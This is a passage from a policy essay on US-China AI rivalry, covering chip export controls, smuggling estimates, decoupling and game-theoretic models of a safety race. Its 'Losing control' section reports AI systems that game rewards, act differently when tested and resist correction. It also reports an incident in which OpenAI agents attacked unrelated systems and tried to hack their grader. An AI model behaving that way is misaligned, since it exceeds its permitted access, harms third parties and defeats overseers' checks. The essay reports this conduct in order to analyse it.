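- attacking the satellites that track its missiles
- using a single nuclear weapon as a warning

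Each of these could look to the other side like preparation for an all-out attack. A policy of firing on warning is especially hard to fit into Kroenig's argument, because leaders would have a few minutes to judge whether a nuclear war had already begun, and backing down would not help if it had.

His reply also does not cover an attack on AI projects in peacetime. Chinese leaders could hope that any conflict over a sabotaged data centre would stay well short of nuclear war, though they might be wrong about how Washington would respond.

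### How a leader could reassure its rival

If the danger comes from what China fears, the United States could try to reduce that fear without giving up its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. This is harder than reassuring a rival about present weapons. The United States would become much stronger, so losses that seem large today might later seem trivial to it. Its intentions could also change, because a new president took office or because great power tempted the current one.

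Governments usually make a promise credible by attaching a cost to it. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of cost:

| Kind of cost | When the United States would pay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it broke its promise, for example through a loss of reputation | A dominant country might not care about its reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it did later | An aggressive government would pay it too |
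| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it did | An aggressive government would pay it too |
| Reducible cost | Now, with repayment if it kept its promise | The sum might be too small to matter |

A sunk cost signals sincerity only when an insincere government would be unwilling to incur it. Here an aggressive government has more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive war, because it plans to dominate its rivals afterwards, so it would incur the cost at least as readily.

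Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising. For example, the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. They call this idea speculative, and it is hard to imagine any American government agreeing to it soon. They also discuss weapons that could fire only in response to aggression, and AI systems that would refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. Nobody yet knows how to make an AI system refuse reliably, and China would have to verify that the United States had no other system without the restriction.

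More ordinary measures include regular talks, written rules for how the government uses AI, closer oversight of secret weapons programmes and a stronger role for Congress in decisions to use force. None would be enough alone. But Patell and Guest point out that China may not need complete reassurance. Its leaders may already doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will gain one or that Washington would use it to destroy them. If so, modest additional reassurance could be enough to prevent an attack, and it would need to last only until China caught up.

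American conduct in 2026 makes it harder to reassure China even modestly, because if China feared losing its deterrent, it could expect to be treated like Venezuela and Iran. Patell and Guest suggest that requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike would make an American promise more believable. Members of Congress have introduced several bills since 2014 to strengthen congressional control over the use of force, but Patell and Guest report that none of those they examined became law.

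## Do export controls and decoupling make conflict less likely?

Since 2019 the United States has used its technological lead to limit what Chinese companies can buy. Supporters hope that these export controls, which ban certain sales abroad or require a license for them, will preserve the lead that they think deters China. Critics reply that the controls do little to preserve it. They also fear that the controls push the two countries towards decoupling, the deliberate cutting of links in trade, investment, research or supply, which would remove one of China's reasons to avoid a war.

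### How a chip control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the American export control system. It restricts some goods because of what they can do and some sales because of who is buying. Selling American technology to a company on its Entity List, such as Huawei, requires a licence even for many goods that other Chinese companies can buy without one.

For AI chips, the main test is "total processing performance", or TPP:

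TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Under the US rules of October 2023, a data-centre chip needs a licence for China if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. A second test, based on performance per square millimetre, covers smaller chips that a buyer could combine. Nvidia designed its H20 for the Chinese market with a TPP of about 2,370, just below the 2,400 at which some weaker chips began to need a licence. The H20 calculated more slowly than the H100, but its fast memory made it good at running trained models.

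Export controls on chipmaking machines depend mainly on what the buyer's factory can produce. Since October 2022, American suppliers have needed a licence to equip Chinese factories that make advanced processors or memory. China also cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines. In an interview with The Wire China, Sullivan credits the first Trump administration with blocking those sales.

The controls also apply to companies outside the United States. Under the "foreign direct product rule", a chip made in Taiwan with American software or machines can need an American licence. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses both, so TSMC has to follow the American rules.

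### Measures and countermeasures

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Puts Huawei on the Entity List | |
| October 2022 | Requires licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines | |
| July 2023 | | Announces licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips |
| October 2023 | Extends the controls to chips that Nvidia had adapted for China | |
| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory | Bans exports of gallium and germanium to the United States |
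| April 2025 | Raises tariffs to 145 percent and requires a licence for the H20 | Requires licences for seven rare earths and magnets made from them |
| July 2025 | Allows H20 sales again | Soon restricts H20 imports itself |
| September–October 2025 | Extends the Entity List to majority-owned subsidiaries | Greatly widens its rare-earth controls |
| November 2025 | Suspends the subsidiary rule for a year | Suspends the October controls for a year |
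| December 2025–January 2026 | Permits sales of the H200 | Requires companies to get approval before buying it |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote access to AI chips | Extends its suspension to 10 January 2027 |

The H200 decision was a sharp reversal because that chip has more than six times the H20's TPP. Trump said Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if 25 percent of the proceeds went to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). BIS then began reviewing applications case by case.

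Washington also made it easier for the foreign branches of Chinese companies to buy chips when, in May 2025, it stopped enforcing a worldwide licensing system from the last days of Biden's presidency. The Commerce Department acted to close this gap a year later. By then hundreds of thousands of chips had gone through it, according to one industry source in The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*.

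Chinese companies could still get around the limits on chip shipments by renting chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule meant to stop this. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to any data centre in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though it largely exempts American-owned buyers there.

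The limit of twelve million TPP equals about 760 H100s. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips of similar speed to train its V3 model in 2024, so a data centre that rented out a cluster of that size to a Chinese developer would now be well over the limit. Several unconnected data centres could each stay below it, and together they might provide enough chips to run a model for customers, but training a large model usually requires thousands of closely linked chips.

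### "Small yard, high fence"

Sullivan, who oversaw the 2022 controls, calls the approach behind them "small yard, high fence". It strictly bans selling China a short list of technologies with serious military uses and leaves everything else open to trade. Sullivan told The Wire China that the United States continued to sell China many chips for games and ordinary electronics. He would have kept the H200 on the banned list.

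A small yard was also supposed to limit retaliation. Sullivan says that by restricting only a few goods, the Biden administration showed Beijing that it could do much more but was choosing not to. He thinks this worked, because China's limits on gallium and germanium were "quite manageable".

The "small yard" of restricted technologies has grown, according to *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an Asia Society essay by Graylin, a technology executive who spent decades working with China. Graylin writes that American restrictions now affect chips, the machines that print them, design software, memory, chemicals and AI models, among other things. The Biden administration itself added some biotechnology equipment and limited American investment in Chinese quantum computing. In October 2026 Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, according to Xinhua's *China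 firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). That order restricts what American agencies may use rather than what China may buy, but Beijing protested against it in much the same terms as export controls.

Even a short list of controlled items can look like an attempt to hold back a whole country if it includes the chips behind a general-purpose technology. In 2022 Sullivan also said the United States had to keep "as large a lead as possible" in some technologies. Chinese officials can point to that remark when they accuse Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries, an accusation a foreign ministry spokesperson made in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

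### Have the controls preserved the lead?

The best evidence that the controls work is China's shortage of compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. The Institute for Progress (2026), an American think tank, estimated that the H200 rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make in 2026. That gives a sense of how much computing power the controls hold back.

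**Smuggling.** Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. It made two separate estimates of the same quantity and combined them:

- For the first, it added up chips that prosecutors and journalists said had disappeared from legal supply chains, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted these for false allegations and then allowed for undetected smuggling, assuming that only about a quarter of cases come to light. This gave a median of 530,000.
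- For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell, and added an allowance for buyers who did not use dealers. This gave 700,000.

The two results are close, but the 90 percent confidence range for the combined estimate runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The main uncertainty is the amount of undetected smuggling. A few large allegations also account for most of the known chips. In the biggest case, prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Another concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could find about 86,000 of them at the company's sites. Not all of these allegations have been tested in court.

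C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, found from purchase records that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. The number of chips is tiny, but the purchases suggest that even institutions connected to the military can get some.

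Smuggling on the scale Epoch AI estimates is a serious leak in the export controls, but China would probably have bought far more chips if sales had been legal. Based on Epoch AI's figures, a million H200s would increase China's computing power at the end of 2025 by about half. Smuggled chips also cost more, often one and a half to two times the original price, and come without the manufacturer's normal support.

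Epoch AI's estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and use over the internet, a practice that was generally legal before the November rule. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes renting as the easiest option for companies that cannot import chips. It may also explain part of Moonshot's success with Kimi K3, if the White House is right about the banned chips in Thailand. In CFR's interview, McGuire argues that computing power is the right thing to restrict because distillation replaces only part of the work of training a model. A Chinese company that copies answers from Claude still needs chips for the rest of the training and for serving its customers.

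DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would have cost $5.6 million at rental prices. This figure leaves out salaries and earlier experiments. DeepSeek also used H800s, which Nvidia had sold to China legally until the October 2023 revision. V3 is therefore weak evidence of how well the stricter rules work, though many people took its low cost as proof that the export controls had failed. Chinese developers also usually publish their methods, and American companies can apply them with many more chips.

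**Chinese chips.** Graylin argues that denying American chips to China speeds up the development of alternatives such as Huawei's Ascend chips. Sullivan answers that Beijing had made a domestic chip industry a top priority long before the controls. China's national chip investment fund, set up in 2014, supports his point. But before the controls, Chinese AI developers had little reason to use Huawei's chips because they could buy better ones from Nvidia. Now Huawei has customers who need its chips and help it fix their faults, and DeepSeek and Z.ai have adapted models to run on Chinese hardware.

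Huawei's early progress also depended partly on foreign suppliers. TSMC made large numbers of processors for Huawei's Ascend chips after a front company ordered them, and Chinese companies stockpiled South Korean memory before the December 2024 controls. As these stocks run out, Huawei will depend more on Chinese factories that cannot buy the best machines. Graylin accepts that the machine controls have limited Chinese chipmakers in the short term, and puts Chinese alternatives one to two generations behind.

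Beijing limited purchases of the H20 after Washington allowed them again. It also required approval for each purchase of the H200, and by the spring of 2026 remarks by the American commerce secretary suggested that Nvidia had not sold any to China. Chinese leaders seem willing to slow their own AI companies for a time to give Chinese chipmakers a market. This weakens the main argument for allowing the sales, that they would keep China dependent on American technology. The Institute for Security and Technology found no sign that the H200 policy was changing China's plans. Beijing's restrictions also weaken Sullivan's argument that it wants the controls gone because they are effective, since a government desperate for chips would have bought the H200s at once.

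The evidence suggests that the controls have preserved a large American lead in computing power but have had a much smaller effect on the gap between American and Chinese AI models. Graylin says that the model gap shrank from at least a year to two or three months while the controls grew stricter. Most other estimates of the gap are larger and suggest that China has kept pace without catching up. A steady gap could mean that the controls have stopped China from catching up, or that Chinese companies can stay that close behind with few chips. It is hard to tell which, because no one can observe how China would have done without the controls.

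### What decoupling costs

Export controls also hurt the companies that lose sales. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani et al., 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers had become targets of export controls with similar suppliers that had no such customers. In the weeks after an announcement, affected suppliers' share prices fell about 2.5 percent relative to what the market would predict, a loss in market value of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell.

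The study's findings about trade matter more for the idea of a small yard, because they show that a government can restrict a few goods and still cause a wider separation. Affected suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones the controls did not cover, and did not replace them with new partners in the United States or friendly countries. Companies may cut these ties because they fear the next rule, or because checking every customer costs too much.

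Decoupling may also make Chinese research look stronger than it is. *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) measures how closely the two countries' technologies were connected by how often inventors in each country cited the other country's patents rather than their own country's. In fields that were decoupling, Chinese companies produced more patents but had lower productivity and market value. China then tended to become more dependent on American technology in those fields, and the two countries later became more integrated again. The data end before the chip controls of 2022, and integration was increasing overall for most of the period. China may not return to American chips in the same way if both governments are determined to prevent it.

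The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has modelled more extreme cases. A 2021 study found that splitting the world into separate technology blocs could cost many countries about 5 percent of their output. In 2023 IMF staff estimated that trade barriers could cost between 0.2 and 7 percent of world output in the long term, depending on their severity. With technological decoupling as well, some countries could lose 8 to 12 percent. The estimates vary with assumptions about how far countries separate and how easily companies find new suppliers. Limited controls on chips would cost far less than the worst case.

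### Does trade keep the peace?

Liberal theorists have long argued that trade discourages war because war would interrupt it. Many realists, who emphasize competition for power and security, reply that a country that depends on others for vital goods may fight to secure them. Both sides can cite historical examples. Britain and Germany were major trading partners in 1914, and the European Union bought more than 40 percent of its imported gas from Russia before the invasion of Ukraine. The United States and the Soviet Union traded very little but never fought each other directly.

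In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Copeland tries to explain both outcomes. He argues that the amount of trade today matters less than how much trade leaders expect in the future. A dependent country that expects to keep buying what it needs has a strong reason to preserve peace, while one that expects others to cut it off may attack before it weakens. A simplified version of his reasoning is

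value of peace = pB − (1 − p)A

where p is the chance that trade stays open, B is the benefit of trade, and A is the harm from losing it. Suppose a government expects a war to be worth −3:

| Dependence on trade | Chance that trade stays open | Value of peace | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (B = A = 10) | 90% | 8 | Peace |
| High (B = A = 10) | 20% | −6 | War |
| Low (B = A = 2) | 90% | 1.6 | Peace |
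| Low (B = A = 2) | 20% | −1.2 | Peace |

With high dependence, this government would prefer war once it thought the chance of open trade was below 35 percent. With low dependence, it would never prefer war, but it would also have less to lose from one. If Copeland is right, the dangerous time is the middle of a decoupling, when a country still needs the other's goods but no longer expects to get them.

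Copeland's best-known example is Japan in 1941, which got about 80 percent of its oil from the United States. In July, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, Washington froze Japan's assets, which in practice stopped American oil sales. With oil stocks for about two years at most, Japan decided to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies and attack the American fleet that might interfere. But Japan had already been fighting in China for four years, and the embargo was a response to its expansion. Continued sales would also have supplied Japan's war.

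China's position today is less desperate than Japan's was in 1941. Japan's fleet could not sail without oil, but a Chinese AI company that can't buy Nvidia chips can use slower ones, rent some abroad or wait for Huawei to make better ones. China also could not solve the shortage by conquering Taiwan, because the captured factories would soon need foreign parts. If a war might become nuclear, it would be worth far less than −3, so even very poor expectations about trade would not make war attractive. An embargo on most of China's trade, or on its imported oil and food, would resemble the 1941 embargo much more closely than chip controls do.

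Chip controls could still affect expectations if Chinese leaders see them as the first step toward broader restrictions. The rules have grown stricter over time, and Morrison Foerster describes the long-term trend as clear despite the reversals. Sullivan opposes full decoupling because ordinary trade benefits American families, but an American promise to stop at chips would be more credible if the list of controls had stopped growing.

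Some evidence also suggests that the world is separating into economic blocs. In *Changing Global Linkages* (2024), Gopinath and colleagues at the IMF sorted countries into an American-leaning group, a Chinese-leaning group and a neutral one. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, trade between the American- and Chinese-leaning groups fell about 12 percent more than trade within them, and investment fell about 20 percent more. Neutral countries reduced the effect by trading with both groups. The November chip rule makes that harder because it treats Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries that trade with both sides as likely smuggling routes.

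### Dependence as a weapon

Trade can also give one country a way to hurt another. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) called this "weaponized interdependence". They pointed out that global networks often run through a few hubs, and that a government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). For example, Iran found it much harder to sell oil after the banking network SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks in 2012 under Western pressure.

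The chip supply chain has several chokepoints, including Nvidia's designs, American design software, ASML's machines and TSMC's factories. The United States has legal power over Nvidia and the design software, and can influence ASML and TSMC through the foreign direct product rule and its allies. China has similar power over processed rare earths. In October 2025 it adopted its own version of the American rule. Foreign companies would have needed Chinese permission to export some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 percent of the goods' value.

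If Farrell and Newman are right, dependence cannot guarantee peace by itself, because a threatened country will try to escape it. These efforts can make both countries safer from blackmail, but they also leave each with less to lose if relations break down.

### Did mutual dependence produce restraint?

The struggle over rare earths is the best recent test, because each country could seriously harm the other. When China began to require licences for rare-earth exports in April 2025, carmakers outside China ran short of magnets within weeks, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for several days. Washington responded in May by restricting exports of chip-design software and jet-engine parts. The two governments eased these measures over the summer.

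In late September the United States extended the Entity List to subsidiaries, which affected thousands more companies. China answered with its much wider rare-earth controls, and Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. Three weeks later he and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to the truce. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the October controls also covered industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. China's April licensing rules stayed in place.

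Mutual vulnerability led both governments to back down, but it did not stop either from using its economic weapons. Each side seems to have needed to see how much damage the other could do. Learning this way does fairly limited harm when the damage is a closed car factory, but it would do far more if the weapons were missiles.

Sullivan, by contrast, told The Wire China that the 145 percent tariffs showed no restraint and left Beijing feeling that it had to hit back hard, whereas Biden's narrower controls had met a limited response. The comparison supports restricting only a "small yard" of technologies, but China had also spent the intervening years building its own system of export licences, so the breadth of the US measures may not fully explain its stronger response. It had already banned sales of gallium and germanium to the United States in December 2024, while Biden was still president.

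Both governments have since kept the truce while adding restrictions elsewhere. In June 2026, after Washington moved against chip sales to the foreign branches of Chinese companies, China's commerce ministry only protested, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). In August the ministry tightened controls on drone parts and technology for the United States and put six American entities on a list for countermeasures. It was responding to American restrictions on Chinese robots, routers and other equipment, and to Washington's addition of more than 40 Chinese entities to a forced-labour list. The ministry called its response "generally restrained" in Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026). A government has an obvious interest in describing itself this way, but the countermeasures did not include a return to the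 October rare-earth controls.

China then extended the truce for only two months. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reports that the two sides were still working on $60 billion of tariff cuts and that China would keep watching Washington's actions. A week later, the United States announced the remote-access rule. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the meeting produced no new agreement on rare earths or technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new chip rule to test the truce.

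China has shown less restraint towards Japan. Beijing restricted rare-earth exports to Japan during the dispute over Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan, The Wire China reports. Japan could withhold chemicals and machines that Chinese chip factories need, but doing so on its own against a much larger neighbour would be risky. Dependence seems to have restrained China more when the other side could clearly retaliate.

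The truce may also have restrained the United States in ways that weaken deterrence. Sullivan fears that by talking so openly about its need for rare earths, Washington has convinced Beijing that China can stop American actions it dislikes. Early in 2026 Trump postponed an arms sale to Taiwan because he worried about upsetting Xi before a visit to China, according to a New York Times report cited by The Wire China. The reported reason was the visit, not rare earths, but if China could use its control of minerals to delay weapons that make an invasion harder, economic peace would weaken military deterrence.

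### Using leverage before it fades

Both countries are using the truce to become less dependent on each other. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. China is supporting Huawei and limiting purchases from Nvidia. If these efforts succeed, the leverage China gets from magnets and the US gets from chips will shrink. A government that expects to lose leverage has some reason to use it early, much as a declining state in Fearon's account has a reason to fight early. But an economic threat is useful only while the government holds something back, so carrying it out too soon wastes it.

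None of this shows that trade would prevent a war over Taiwan. Trade is not among the three things ODNI expects Beijing to consider before using force, and Chinese leaders who thought Taiwan was about to become independent might accept enormous economic losses. The rare-earth truce shows only that both governments will compromise over tariffs and exports when the costs become high enough.

Decoupling's effect on the risk of war depends largely on which ties a country cuts. An F-35 fighter contains more than 400 kilograms of rare earths, and many guided missiles use rare-earth magnets. China would surely stop supplying them in a war, and under its October 2025 rules it would have refused most licences for foreign military users even in peacetime. If the United States built its own supply for weapons, it could replace lost missiles more reliably and would have less reason to give in to threats.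 China would lose very little trade, because military buyers use only a small share of the world's magnets. Ending trade in clothes, toys and farm goods would do almost nothing for American forces and would leave millions of Chinese and American workers with less to lose from a war.

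## Does the race push both countries to cut safety?

American leaders want to stay ahead of China partly to keep the peace, but trying to stay ahead could make AI more dangerous. Testing a model, guarding it against theft and correcting its faults all take time. A developer that fears losing may skip some of this work, and its rival may then do the same. The result would be a race to the bottom, in which each side lowers its safety standards because it fears the other will.

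### Losing control

Rendall and colleagues count loss of control over AI as a third danger of a race, besides defeat and war. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding good results, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. A system can also behave well in training for reasons nobody understands, then act differently elsewhere. Tests may miss this because the best systems can often detect when they are being tested. In the worst case, a system far more capable than people would pursue goals nobody gave it and resist correction. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of the researchers who responded saw at least an even chance that AI would be seeking power by 2043.

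In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents showed a mild version of the problem when it attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program grading it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the economic damage was minimal. But he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's forecast about a competitor's product, though Amodei added that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

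An accident on that scale would hurt people in both countries, whichever one caused it. Each side therefore has reason to be careful, but also to doubt that its own care will be enough.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety a developer gives up when a rival is close behind. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first, so skimping on safety makes a team faster. The winner's s is also the chance that its AI works as planned rather than causing a disaster.

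Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team hates losing to that rival. The team does not mind who wins if e = 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose that both teams know each other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can let it win and expect

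s(1 − e)

Or the rival can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − D, and expect about

s − D

The rival has no reason to overtake as long as the first amount is at least as large as the second, which means that s is no more than D/e. The leader therefore chooses

s = D/e

or complete safety, s = 1, if its lead is larger than e.

| Leader's advantage (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
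|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

In the model, doubling the lead raises safety as much as halving the enmity, so people who want a bigger American lead and people who want less rivalry can both cite it. But the two aims can conflict. If export controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but doubled the enmity from 0.5 to 1, safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.3.

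Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information about teams' capabilities usually increases the risk of disaster. In their model, when two teams have the greatest enmity and their capabilities could fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if neither team knows any capability, even its own. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance averages 67 percent, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay ahead. With five teams, the figures are 80 and 83 percent. Published tests that show a rival catching up could therefore do some harm, though Armstrong and his colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

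The number of teams matters because the United States does not race as a single team. American AI companies are usually only a few months apart, according to *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), an account of Amodei's views by the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. The lead that matters to OpenAI's managers is their lead over Anthropic or Google. The United States could be far ahead of China while none of its companies felt able to slow down.

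Nobody can convert a lead of six months into a value of D, so the percentages in the table are not forecasts. The model also assumes that all safety work slows development, when some of it makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster harms everyone equally. A company that expected to suffer most from its own accident would have more reason to be careful.

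### When racing looks rational

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) asked when governments would choose to race. In their model, two countries each decide whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to speed up and neglect safety. The first to develop it receives A and the second receives B. If either speeds up, both lose c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe. If only one speeds up, the cautious country still has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first.

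Speeding up alone gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B) and costs it c. Racing is therefore the better choice, whatever the other country does, if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

This is a prisoner's dilemma: both countries race, although both would be better off if neither did. If c is larger than the gain, they are in a coordination game. Neither has a reason to abandon caution as long as it trusts the other to stay cautious. These are one country's payoffs if A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25:

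| Shared cost (c) | Both cautious | Only this country races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

If the danger from racing is small, a country facing a cautious rival does better by racing, scoring 7 instead of the 6 it would get by staying cautious. If the danger is large, the country does worse by racing. Persuading both governments that the danger is large could therefore end the race, but only if each could check what the other was doing.

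In both rows, a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. This is because Abraham and colleagues assume, as a stated simplification, that one racing country creates as much danger as two. If a second racer added to the danger, holding back might still be worthwhile. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model, in which competitors race however large the shared catastrophe would be. By contrast, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) found that risks that accumulate on the way to AGI could create conditions for cooperation.

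The LessWrong essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the comparison. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. That is doubtful if an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers, because a country would gain nothing by causing the disaster before its rival did. Whether governments are in a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on how dangerous they believe the technology is. The American and Chinese governments may disagree about the danger, a case that Abraham and colleagues leave out.

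In another version of the model, the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives and profit from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. While AGI seems far away, those profits matter most, and each country can punish the other later for speeding up. As AGI seems to get closer, the prize for being first matters more, so caution could be hardest to sustain when the systems are most powerful.

### Can a lead be "cashed in"?

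Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used similar reasoning to argue for racing. In his view, a country with no lead could not slow down without falling behind. In June 2024 he wrote that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead if it needed time to make AI safe. For example, it could do extra work on alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend, while AI was rapidly improving itself. Washington could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

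Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is not even in a country's own interest. They define racing as letting the wish to reach AGI first drive a country's AI policy. A racing country tries to avoid rules that would slow its own developers, and tries to slow its competitors. Aschenbrenner's plan requires the same government to do the opposite later, when AGI seems closest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers, and expect racing to leave too little time for safety research.

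Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would want to use its lead to work on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration wants to do so. They also warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home.

The autumn of 2026 offered a first test of whether a leader would spend its advantage. On 12 September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the OpenAI incident had shown what could go wrong. He proposed three steps:

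- Each leading developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company with nearly the access of an employee.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed with Amodei. Trump responded the next day that he did not want to lose the American edge over China (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said that winning would help address the risks. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) described Congress as divided and inactive. But later that month the White House endorsed steps like Amodei's first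 one in a voluntary accord with AI companies.

The clearest case of a developer using its lead to work on safety came at the end of November, when Anthropic disclosed that it had postponed training its next model. Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) that the company wanted to address safety and security concerns first. Training was due to start in November and will now begin in January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. 爱范儿 reported that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work and would wait longer if that work was not ready by January.

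Six weeks is roughly a quarter of a six-month lead over China, and a larger share of a lead over another American company only two or three months behind. Anthropic gave up this time less than two weeks after selling shares to the public, when investors had most reason to care about its position. Still, it could keep improving its existing models in the meantime, so it is unclear how much progress it lost.

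Anthropic also set itself a 14-day wait between finishing a new model and using it to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *美国巨头“摔杯为号”！同意推迟模型训练，人类应该拿回AI的控制权了* (2026). Anthropic would thus accept a delay at least four times as long if its competitors had to accept it too. This fits the models of a race well, as does the behaviour of Google DeepMind, whose new head had just credited AI-assisted research with helping to speed up the company's releases.

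In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial incentives cause a race to the bottom, but objected to letting companies police themselves. Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei proposed to slow it. A leading company might favour slowing down because doing so would protect its lead, whatever it thinks about safety.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) cites the race with China as one reason to reject a pause, saying that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also believes that careful developers can make the risks very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

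### Could the United States afford to slow down?

*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) makes the common objection that if American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, a lead of several months could disappear within a year.

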